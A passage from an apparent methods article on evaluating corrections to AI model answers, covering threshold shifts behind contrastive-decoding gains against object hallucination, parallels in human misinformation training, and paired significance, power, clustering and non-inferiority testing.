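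More suspicion can still be useful where missing a false item is especially harmful. But a developer with access to the model's probabilities can get it just by changing the threshold for calling an item false, so a complicated correction should outperform that adjustment.

### Invented objects in images

Contrastive decoding, a well-known family of methods, seems to have gained much of its reputation from a shift in threshold. It tries to stop multimodal models from claiming to see objects that aren't in a picture. The model runs twice, once on the real input and once on a version altered to make it invent more objects. In the usual setting, each possible token's final score is twice its score from the real input minus its score from the altered one.

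The methods differ in what they alter. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image the model attends to least.

Much of the evidence for these methods came from POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for half of them. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that the methods mostly made models say "yes" more often.

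They also built two sham corrections that nobody would expect to reduce invented objects. One asks the model to answer "yes" whenever possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows results, in percentages, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two parts of POPE. One part uses COCO photographs and randomly chosen absent objects, and the other uses GQA images and absent objects that are especially plausible in the scene. Because half of the objects asked about are present, the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

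| Images and method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, baseline | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| COCO, sham prompt | 87.6 | 40.2 | 77.8 | 2.6 |
| COCO, sham rule for close calls | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |
| GQA, baseline | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
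| GQA, sham prompt | 80.5 | 55.9 | 86.4 | 25.4 |
| GQA, sham rule for close calls | 76.4 | 65.9 | 92.3 | 39.5 |

VCD is meant to reduce invented objects, but on the COCO images it made the model claim to see almost four times as many absent objects. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points because the model overlooked fewer real ones. By the formula above, d′ fell from about 2.7 to about 2.5. The sham rule for close calls had higher accuracy than VCD and fewer invented objects.

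On the GQA images, the baseline already answered "yes" to more than half of the questions. VCD and the sham rule both raised that share, which lowered accuracy.

When noise covers the image, the model detects fewer objects and answers "no" more often. On the COCO questions, it answered "yes" for only 28.2% of the noisy images. Subtracting those scores from the originals therefore shifts the answer towards "yes", whether or not the object is there.

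Yin and colleagues identified a second source of apparent gains in tests that randomly sample the model's answer from its probabilities. Contrastive methods include a rule that discards any token much less likely than the top one. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would sometimes produce "yes". The rule removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly, even without any contrast between images.

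The rule alone accounts for much of the improvement, though not always most of it. With random selection on the GQA images, it accounted for 1.2 of VCD's 1.3-point gain on the part with plausible absent objects, and for 1.6 of the 2.8-point gain on the part with random ones. On the random part for COCO, it accounted for 1.8 of 4.2 points. The baseline answered "yes" too rarely there, so the extra "yes" answers probably account for the rest.

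Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold explanation in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They added the same constant, which contains no information about any image, to the model's preference for "yes" on each of 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. The best constant raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, while SID reached 85.9% and VCD and ICD both reached 85.0%. The researchers chose that constant on the same questions they scored it on, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions can't have inflated the result much.

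Replacing each method's adjustments with their average keeps the shift common to all questions and removes everything specific to each one. This raised accuracy for VCD and SID and lowered it by 0.1 points for ICD.

The methods are meant to push answers about invented objects towards "no" and leave answers about real ones alone. VCD pushed 96.5% of the model's false "yes" answers further towards "yes". Ranking answers by how far VCD pushed them away from "yes" separated false ones from true ones with an area under the curve of 0.52, close to guessing. ICD and SID reached 0.64 and 0.69, so their adjustments carried some information about which answers were false. Bendre and colleagues describe the adjustment as unrelated to hallucination, which fits VCD better than SID. But SID still pushed false answers towards "yes" on average, though less strongly than true ones, and a single constant performed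 better than SID.

This internal analysis covers one fairly old model and one test. The broader result has more support because Yin and colleagues also tried VCD and SID on written captions, which have no "yes" answer to favour. When the model always chose its most likely token, the share of captions with at least one invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

Yin and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many right answers a method changes to wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, evaluators should count these changes separately for items whose answer is "yes" and items whose answer is "no". Most of the answers VCD fixes would then be about objects in the image, and most of those it breaks would be about absent objects.

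### Training people to recognise misinformation

Researchers who study human readers have had a similar dispute. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, criticised studies that ask people to rate only false items. An intervention that made people distrust everything would succeed in such a study, but it could do more harm than good because most of the news people encounter is true.

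Guay and colleagues recommend using discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, as the main outcome. Researchers should then look at each average separately, because different interventions can have the same effect on discernment. One might lower belief in false items by 0.5 points and in true items by 0.2, while another raises belief in true items by 0.5 and in false items by 0.2, and both would improve discernment by 0.3. When Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven studies, they found examples in which belief in false items fell significantly but discernment didn't change.

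A large experiment by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that loss of belief in true claims was common. The researchers recruited 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each person saw one of six interventions or none, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The interventions were fact-checks, tips for spotting bad information, and news coverage of misinformation, each in its usual form and in a version the researchers had redesigned to cause less distrust.

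In the United States and Poland, almost all the interventions reduced belief in false claims but also in true ones. The redesigned versions were generally no better than the usual ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The American participants answered again a week later, and both the benefit and the harm had disappeared.

The sharpest disagreement concerns Bad News, an online game in which players build a following by spreading misinformation and so learn its techniques. In 2020, *Good News about Bad News* reported a randomised trial in which the game made players rate false tweets as less reliable (d = 0.60). Here d is the difference between averages in standard deviations, not d′. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) points out that participants also rated three true tweets, but the published report left out those ratings.

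Modirrousta-Galian and Higham restored those tweets when they reanalysed the available experiments in 2023. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve and, separately, how inclined people were to call items false. In that trial, the game's effect on discrimination was d = 0.09 and not significant, while its effect on the inclination to say "false" was 0.47. In all but two of the cases they examined, the game increased suspicion without improving discrimination.

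One exception used true headlines so famous that players rated them near the top of the scale before the game, so the game's effect on discrimination could not be measured accurately. The other, a study of 1,002 people in India, found a clear improvement in discrimination (d = 0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. If the second set was easier, scores would have risen even if the game had no effect.

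*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated that study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two headline sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly. Each set had only two true headlines, so each person's score was a rough measurement. Two of the three researchers had also written the earlier critique. The paper summarizes newer experiments by other teams, some of which found small improvements in discrimination, up to d = 0.19.

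*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) combined 42 studies of training that exposes people to weakened misinformation. After training, people found false items less credible (d = −0.36) and true items more credible (d = 0.20). More suspicion alone would have lowered both ratings, so at least some of these programmes seem to teach people to tell true from false, even if Bad News mostly doesn't.

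*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) reported that playing the game *Bad News* significantly improved discernment in two large experiments. Trust in real news fell in the first experiment, and in the second it fell for one set of items and rose for the other. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the first experiment, which had 1,216 players, and found an effect on discrimination of only 0.02. The two analyses can reach different conclusions because a change in people's overall willingness to call things false can alter the difference between two averages, just as it can alter balanced accuracy.

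*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 American Psychological Association consensus statement, suggests that some of the added suspicion comes from the studies themselves. If most of the items in a study are false, participants may notice and start rating everything lower. The Indian headline sets, with six false items and two true ones, could have had this effect. The mix can't affect a model this way if it receives each item in a fresh prompt. But a developer who adjusts a warning until it works on a mostly misleading tuning set can introduce the same suspicion through the prompt.

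## Testing the gain with McNemar's test

A correction can fix more answers than it breaks only because the test set happened to contain items that suit it. In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test that measures how easily chance could produce such a result. His test treats the items as a random sample from a larger population of similar items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that without this assumption there is nothing to test, because the difference on the sampled items is already known.

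### Why only changed answers count

Items that the model gets right both with and without the correction, or wrong both times, add nothing to the net change, (F − B)/n. Only the discordant items, those the correction fixed or broke, can show which version is better.

If the correction has no net effect in the population, a discordant item is as likely to be fixed as broken, so F follows a binomial distribution with F + B trials and probability one half. Such a correction could still change half of all answers, as long as it fixes and breaks equally many on average.

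*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes 8 answers and breaks 1. If the method had no net effect, these nine changes would be like fair coin tosses, with 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. One outcome has no broken answers and nine have exactly one, so ten are at least as favourable to the method as the observed result. Another ten are at least as uneven in the other direction. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if there is no net effect, is therefore 20/512, or 0.039. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is at most 0.05.

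With more discordant items, a normal curve approximates the binomial distribution well. F has a mean of (F + B)/2 and a standard deviation of √(F + B)/2, so its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

z = (F − B) / √(F + B)

Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic:

χ² = (F − B)² / (F + B)

A value of 3.84 or more corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 or less. This version of the test is called asymptotic because its approximation improves as F + B grows.

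The unchanged items still affect the size of the result. If a correction breaks 15 answers and fixes 6, p is the same for a test with 124 items as for one with 12,400, but the net loss is 7.3 points in the smaller test and 0.07 points in the larger. The p-value therefore needs an interval beside it. If Δ is the net change and d is the discordant share, (F + B)/n, then an approximate 95% interval is

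Δ ± 1.96 × √((d − Δ²)/n)

In the earlier invented example, a correction fixed 26 of 100 misleading items and broke 6. The statistic is 400/32 = 12.5, with a p-value of about 0.0004, and the interval for the 20-point gain runs from 9.6 to 30.4 points.

### The exact, mid-p and continuity-corrected versions

The exact version adds up the binomial probabilities directly, as in the example with 512 outcomes. If k is the smaller of F and B, and N = F + B, then

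exact p = 2 × [C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, k)] / 2ᴺ

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from N. If F equals B, p is 1. This version never produces more false positives than its nominal rate, but it usually produces far fewer, because p can only take certain values. With five discordant items, the smallest possible p is 0.0625, so even a correction that fixed all five couldn't reach significance.

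The mid-p version reduces this problem by counting only half of the probability of the observed split in each direction:

mid-p = exact p − C(N, k) / 2ᴺ

When F equals B, it is instead 1 minus half of the probability of that split.

Many researchers also use a continuity correction, which changes the statistic to (|F − B| − 1)² / (F + B) and brings the asymptotic p-value close to the exact one.

### One net loss, several p-values

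With table-based answering, Qwen2VL-7B had a net loss of 9 benign answers out of 124. Tonglet and colleagues don't give F and B for this result, so the table shows three of the possible combinations.

| Broken | Fixed | Asymptotic p | Mid-p | Exact p | Continuity-corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.0495 | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

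All three rows have the same accuracies, but the evidence ranges from strong to weak. In the most extreme case, with 60 answers broken and 51 fixed, the asymptotic p would be 0.39. A net loss of 9 is significant only if the correction fixed at most 6 answers under the asymptotic test, 5 under the mid-p test or 4 under the exact test.

Sometimes the accuracies alone can show that a gain is significant. On the misleading charts, the number of right answers rose from 32 to 60, so F + B is at most 92, which would mean the correction broke all 32 of the original right answers. Even then, the statistic would be 28²/92 = 8.5, so p can't exceed about 0.004 in the asymptotic version, and the gain is significant however many answers the correction broke.

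The effect of redrawing is less clear, since it raised the number of correct answers by only 14. That gain has an asymptotic p of at most 0.05 only if redrawing turned no more than 18 correct answers wrong. Tonglet and colleagues report the gain as significant, which implies that redrawing stayed within this limit, but it could still have turned more than half of the previously correct answers wrong.

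Publishing F and B for every comparison would add two columns to a table and let readers run any version of the test. Publishing the result for each item would be better still, because readers could then also account for related items. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) publishes per-item results for all 19 of its models.

### Error rates and power of the versions

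*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the versions of the test by calculating every possible outcome in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, each with 10 to 100 pairs. It also calculates power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. The table shows each version's false-positive rate at a nominal 5% level and the average number of pairs it needs for 80% power when the true difference is 25 points.

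| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 5.0% | 43 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |

The asymptotic version's false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and the test needed almost no extra pairs. A more complex exact test, which also uses the unchanged pairs, performed about as well as mid-p. Fagerland and colleagues recommend never using the ordinary exact version or the continuity correction. They note that their scenarios give extra weight to success rates near 0% and 100%, so average false-positive rates in real studies are probably closer to 5%.

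The differences shrink in larger tests but don't disappear. Kotawala simulated 500-item tests designed to have 80% power. The asymptotic and mid-p versions had a median power of 79%, compared with 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected versions.

Current practice often goes against this advice. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and the continuity correction otherwise. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software package for comparing language models, uses nearly the same rule. According to *TRIAGE*, a medical review, researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. The more cautious exact and continuity-corrected versions miss more real gains, but they don't make a reported gain less believable.

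Mid-p is a sensible default. The asymptotic version is fine with many discordant items, but a correction that fixes four answers and breaks none gets an asymptotic p of 0.046, against a mid-p of 0.0625 and an exact p of 0.125. The evaluator should choose the version before seeing the results, because near the threshold the choice can decide whether the result counts as significant. Kotawala found such a case with over 10,000 items from HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions. One model was right and another wrong on 295 items, and the reverse held on 249. The asymptotic p is 0.049 and the exact p is 0.054, which are too close to justify opposite conclusions.

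### How many items a test needs

The number of items required depends on how large a gain the evaluator wants to detect and on how many answers the correction changes. Kotawala gives a standard formula for paired tests. For a significance level of 0.05 and 80% power, and with d and Δ as above, it becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

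If an evaluator wants to detect a 10-point gain and expects the correction to switch 30% of the answers between right and wrong, the test needs 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.01)/0.01, or about 228 items. If only 15% of the answers switch, 110 items are enough. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about four times as many items, 935 if 30% of the answers switch and 464 if 15% do.

The chart study had 143 misleading items. With 30% turnover, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 12.5 points, which was enough for table-based answering. The warning's 4.9-point gain for Ovis1.6-9B was not significant, but a test this small would often miss a real 5-point gain, so warnings may still help slightly.

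The evaluator can estimate d by running the correction on the tuning items. Before any run, the two expected accuracies give a range for d. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* sets the lower limit at the difference between the accuracies and the upper limit at the value for two unrelated sets of results. If accuracy is expected to rise from 30% to 50%, d should be between 20% and 50%, and the test needs between 32 and 91 items. However, d could exceed this upper limit if the correction mostly breaks right answers and fixes wrong ones.

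Taking Δ from a small pilot that was barely significant is risky. If the true gain equals the observed one, repeating the test with the same number of items gives only about a 50% chance of another significant result. Reaching 80% takes about twice as many items. The smallest gain worth having is a better choice for Δ because it doesn't depend on chance variation in the pilot.

Standard power calculators can also lead to samples that are too small. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 between the results, Kotawala's formula requires 1,028 items. Several popular tools assume two separate groups and report the number of items per group. A user who multiplies that number by 1 minus the correlation, a common adjustment for pairing, gets 515, about half the required number.

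### What an unpaired test loses

An unpaired test compares the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this wastes information. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two accuracies, and r is the correlation between the results on the same items, then the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

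The unpaired test leaves out the last term. When both versions of the system tend to fail on the same items, r is positive and the unpaired standard error is too large. A correction that leaves most answers unchanged usually produces a high r, so pairing matters more here than when comparing two unrelated models.

When the number of right answers drops from 60 to 51 out of 124, the unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.25 regardless of F and B. The paired test gives 0.0495 if the correction breaks 15 answers and fixes 6. If the correction breaks 60 and fixes 51, r is negative and the paired test gives 0.39, so the unpaired p-value is too small.

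In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that the unpaired sample-size calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.

Miller's formula separates variation between questions from the randomness of individual answers, which helps when the model answers each question more than once. Miller's example contains an arithmetic error. It assumes that each model's probability of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Miller calculates that pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, so that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The paired variance under these assumptions is actually 1/12, so 727 questions are enough.

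Both numbers apply only if the evaluator can score each question by the model's exact probability of answering correctly. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the same formula gives a requirement of about 3,600 questions. Miller's suggested minimum of 1,000 questions for new tests is therefore too low to detect a 3-point gain from single answers under these assumptions.

### Several questions about one chart

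McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. In the chart study, 53 of the 124 benign items are questions about 12 charts. The prompt for extracting a table doesn't include the question. Questions about the same chart will therefore normally share a table, so one wrong table can cause several wrong answers.

The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in the data:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

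Here m is the average number of questions per chart, and ρ is the correlation between the changes (fixed, broken or neither) on two questions about the same chart. With 53 questions on 12 charts, m is about 4.4. If we assume ρ is 0.2, the design effect is about 1.7, so the 53 questions carry as much information as about 31 independent ones.

The other 71 benign items each have their own chart, so the full set is equivalent to about 96 independent items instead of 124. In the example with 15 broken and 6 fixed, this raises the asymptotic p from 0.0495 to about 0.08. The true ρ is unknown, and readers can't estimate it without the results for each item.

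Even a very small correlation matters when groups are large. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, has about 859 questions for each of its 14 subjects. For one pair of models, Kotawala found a correlation of only 0.036 within subjects, but it raised the number of questions needed from about 430 to 13,621, a factor of 31.5. For the accuracy of single models, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

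One remedy is to treat each chart as a unit. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* gives a version of McNemar's test for grouped pairs, which Durkalski and colleagues had proposed. For chart k with nₖ questions, let Dₖ = (Fₖ − Bₖ)/nₖ be the net change on that chart. The statistic is

χ² = (Σ Dₖ)² / Σ Dₖ²

Suppose a correction fixes 12 answers and breaks none, but the fixes cover all four questions on each of three charts. The ordinary statistic is 144/12 = 12, with a p-value of 0.0005. In the grouped version, each chart has D = 1, so the statistic is 9/3 = 3 and the p-value is 0.083. The p-value is higher because fixes on only three charts are much weaker evidence than 12 independent fixes. When every chart has one question, the grouped version gives the same result as the ordinary one.

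This version weights every chart equally, however many questions it has. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console* describes a similar calculation that adds up the discordant results for each patient. The normal approximation is unreliable with only a dozen groups. The evaluator can instead reverse the signs of the charts' net changes in every possible combination (4,096 for 12 charts) and count how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. To calculate an interval, Chandrahas's package repeatedly draws whole groups at random instead of individual items.

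The right grouping isn't always obvious. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* grouped cases by the pair of radiologists who read them. In a test of a correction for misleading passages, the groups might be questions that share a retrieved passage, even if the questions are otherwise unrelated.

### Several answers to one question

When a model's answers vary between runs, an evaluator may run every item several times. Five runs on 143 items produce 715 pairs of answers, but entering all 715 into McNemar's test would make the sample look five times as large as it is.

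*PriorProof* (2026) reduces repeated answers on the same pair of items to a single result. Its test contained 76 distinct pairs, 12 of which appeared three times. For those 12, the main analysis used the majority answer, and a check used the first answer. Both gave 8 discordant pairs in one direction and 15 in the other, with an exact p of 0.210.

Using only the first answer discards data, while a majority vote changes the system under test unless users will also get a majority answer. Averaging each item's score across runs avoids both problems. If the baseline gets an item right in two of five runs and the corrected system gets it right in four, the difference for that item is 0.4. A paired test on the 143 differences uses every run and counts each item once. McNemar's test doesn't apply here because the differences can be fractions, but Miller's standard error for paired differences does.

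Extra runs have limited value because they reduce the randomness within each item but not the differences between items. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, two runs per item reduce the variance of a model's average score by a third compared with one run. Four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model may always get right a question it previously got right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it previously got right 40% of the time. This turns randomness within questions into differences between them, which extra runs can't reduce. The test should use the temperature that the system will use in practice.

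Some evaluators want to measure a system's reliability rather than its average accuracy. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) counts the items that a model gets right in all three runs. Each item then has one yes-or-no result, so McNemar's test applies directly.

### Many corrections and models

The chart study's six corrections, three models and two sets of items give 36 tests. If none of the corrections had any effect, an average of about 1.8 tests would still be significant at the 0.05 level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%.

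Tonglet and colleagues don't mention adjusting for this. At least seven of their 36 results were significant, far more than chance would normally produce, but that doesn't show which ones are real.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is at or below that threshold, the result is significant, and the evaluator compares the next p-value with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that result and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

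| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant |
| 0.040 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | Not significant, because the procedure has stopped |

The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with the first threshold, so it would accept only the 0.004.

With 36 tests, the first threshold is 0.0014. In the asymptotic version, Qwen2VL-7B's gain of 28 answers from table-based answering passes if the correction broke no more than 24 of the 32 answers that were right before, which seems very likely. The gain of 14 from redrawing passes only if redrawing broke no more than 2, and the next few thresholds are only slightly less strict. The evidence for redrawing on this model is therefore much weaker than a reader would assume from the label "significant".

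Stricter thresholds require more data. Kotawala calculated that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.1. The evaluator can limit this increase by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. A baseline and six corrections form 21 pairs, but only six include the baseline. It also makes sense to adjust the tests for gains separately from the tests for harm, since a stricter threshold makes a real loss on benign items easier to miss.

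Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to published accuracies for nine language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after adjusting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. The results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

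When comparing more than two systems on the same items, an evaluator can first test whether they differ at all with Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* used it to compare five language models on the same 100 orthodontic questions, with McNemar's test and Holm's correction for individual pairs where needed.

A mixed model can handle all the systems and the related questions in a single analysis. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes each score as a sum:

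score = overall average + system effect + group effect + question effect + noise

The evaluator wants to estimate the system effects. The group and question effects are random, which means the model estimates how much they vary instead of treating each one as a quantity of interest. The question effect serves the same purpose as pairing, because it accounts for some questions being harder for every system.

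Mandujano Reyes tested this on six language models with 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before Holm's correction, but only three did after it. A first version of the mixed model included an effect for each subject but not for each question. Its standard error for a difference was 1.57 points, close to that of an unpaired test, and adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30 points. One of the three remaining pairs then had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

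This model treats right-or-wrong answers as continuous scores, which is an approximation, and Mandujano Reyes suggests checking the results with a logistic version. Its group effect is the same for every system, so it cancels out in a comparison of two systems. If one bad table makes several answers about the same chart wrong, the model needs another term that lets the correction's effect vary from chart to chart. Without that term, the standard error will be too small, just as it is when McNemar's test treats those answers as independent.

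## Testing that benign accuracy has not fallen

McNemar's test can show that a correction lowers benign accuracy, but it can't show that benign accuracy has not fallen. A high p-value may mean that there is no loss, or that the test had too few items to detect one. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned medical researchers against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. They considered this a far greater problem than making too much of a statistically significant but unimportant result.

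### A large loss can be non-significant

InternVL2.5-8B answered 71 of the 124 benign items correctly before redrawing and 65 after, a drop that Tonglet and colleagues found was not statistically significant. They don't publish how many answers redrawing fixed (F) or broke (B), so the following calculation assumes that it fixed 7 and broke 13.

On those counts, the p-value is about 0.18, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −11.9 to +2.2 points. Redrawing may do this model no harm, or it may lower its benign accuracy by more than 10 points. A true loss of 9.7 points would fit the data as well as no loss, because both are 4.8 points from the observed change.

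Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, discuss a trial which concluded that removing the adenoids was not effective against further ear infections. The trial's 95% confidence interval included absolute reductions in risk of up to 18%. It therefore excluded the 25% reduction the researchers had been looking for, but not a smaller one that patients might still want.

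With a large test set, a drop in accuracy can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether changes that make a language model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. With 20,282 items, a drop of 0.29 points was significant. They point out that a model with a significant loss may still be worth using, and that one that barely passes the test may still have lost some accuracy.

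### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the correction does too much harm, and the evaluator needs evidence to reject that assumption. Medical researchers use such tests when a new treatment is more convenient than the standard one and only has to be nearly as good. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a stroke study in which neurologists assess each patient twice on the same day, once by video link and once in person. The study tests whether the remote assessments are correct nearly as often as the in-person ones.

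Before seeing any results, the evaluator sets a non-inferiority margin m, the largest loss of benign accuracy that would be tolerable. The two hypotheses are then

H₀: Δb ≤ −m (the loss is at least as large as the margin)

H₁: Δb > −m (any loss is smaller than the margin)

The evaluator calculates a 95% interval for Δb and rejects H₀ only if the whole interval lies above −m. The interval already used for gains, Δ ± 1.96 × √((d − Δ²)/n), where d is the discordant share, is called the simple or Wald interval. With 7 fixed and 13 broken, it is −4.8 ± 7.0 points. The table shows how to interpret different intervals when the margin is 5 points.

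| 95% interval for Δb | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −3 to +1 | Non-inferior, and no loss detected |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, although accuracy has fallen |
| −12 to +2 | Undecided |
| −9 to −6 | The loss is larger than the margin |

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, as in the second row. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, so all were well inside its margin of 10 points. That margin is wide, however, and some users would care about a difference of 4.8 points.

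The third row is easy to misreport as a failure of the correction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes such results as neither establishing nor excluding equivalence. In one of its comparisons of training settings, the interval for the difference ran from 0.67 to 1.01 points. Its upper end exceeded a 1-point margin by 0.01 points, but the whole interval lay within a 2-point margin.

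Only the lower limit matters for non-inferiority, so the rule is a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses this test with a preregistered margin of 2 points. Some studies use a 90% interval instead of a 95% one, which doubles the risk of wrongly declaring a correction harmless. A claim of equivalence requires the whole interval to lie between −m and +m. A test for harm doesn't need the upper bound, because a gain on benign items isn't harmful.

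None of the three models in the chart study could pass a 5-point margin with redrawing, whatever F and B were. The interval is narrowest when a correction breaks answers and fixes none, and even then its lower limit would be −5.1 points for Qwen2VL-7B, −6.3 for Ovis1.6-9B and −8.6 for InternVL2.5-8B.

These intervals also don't account for questions that share a chart. With the earlier estimate of about 96 independent items, the interval for InternVL2.5-8B widens to between −12.8 and +3.1 points. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for grouped data like this.

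### Nam's test and Tango's interval

The simple interval's width is calculated from the observed counts, so it is too narrow when very few answers change. If a correction changes none of the 124 answers, the interval runs from 0 to 0 and the correction passes any margin, even though 124 unchanged answers can't rule out a loss of one or two points.

In 1997 Nam proposed a test that avoids this by calculating the variance as if the true change were exactly −m. According to Hengelbrock and colleagues, it has become the standard for planning paired studies. The first step is to estimate q, the share of items that the correction would fix if H₀ were only just true:

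k = F + B − m × (2n + F − B)

q = (k + √(k² + 8nFm(1 − m))) / 4n

The test statistic is then

z = ((F − B)/n + m) / √((2q + m(1 − m))/n)

The correction is non-inferior if z is at least 1.96. With a margin of zero, the formula reduces to the one for McNemar's test. If the correction fixes 7 answers and breaks 13, and the margin is 5 points, z is 0.05, so there is almost no evidence that the loss is smaller than 5 points.

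Tango's 1998 interval contains every value of the true change that this kind of test would not reject, so the interval and the test always lead to the same conclusion. It has no simple formula, but a computer can find its limits by trying different margins. The table compares it with the simple interval for 124 items.

| Fixed | Broken | Lower limit, simple | Lower limit, Tango |
|---|---|---|---|
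| 7 | 13 | −11.9 | −12.4 |
| 0 | 2 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

The choice of interval method hardly matters when the correction changes 20 answers. But when it breaks two answers, it passes a 5-point margin with the simple interval and fails with Tango's.

*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) reviews simulations of these and other intervals. The simulations don't agree on a best method. In several, the simple interval was unreliable in small samples, and in some, Tango's was wider than necessary. Bonett and Price's adjustment is easy to do by hand, since it only adds 1 to F, 1 to B and 2 to n before applying the simple formula. For two broken answers it gives a lower limit of −4.7, which would just pass. The evaluator should therefore name the method in advance, and Tango's interval is the more cautious choice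 when few answers change.

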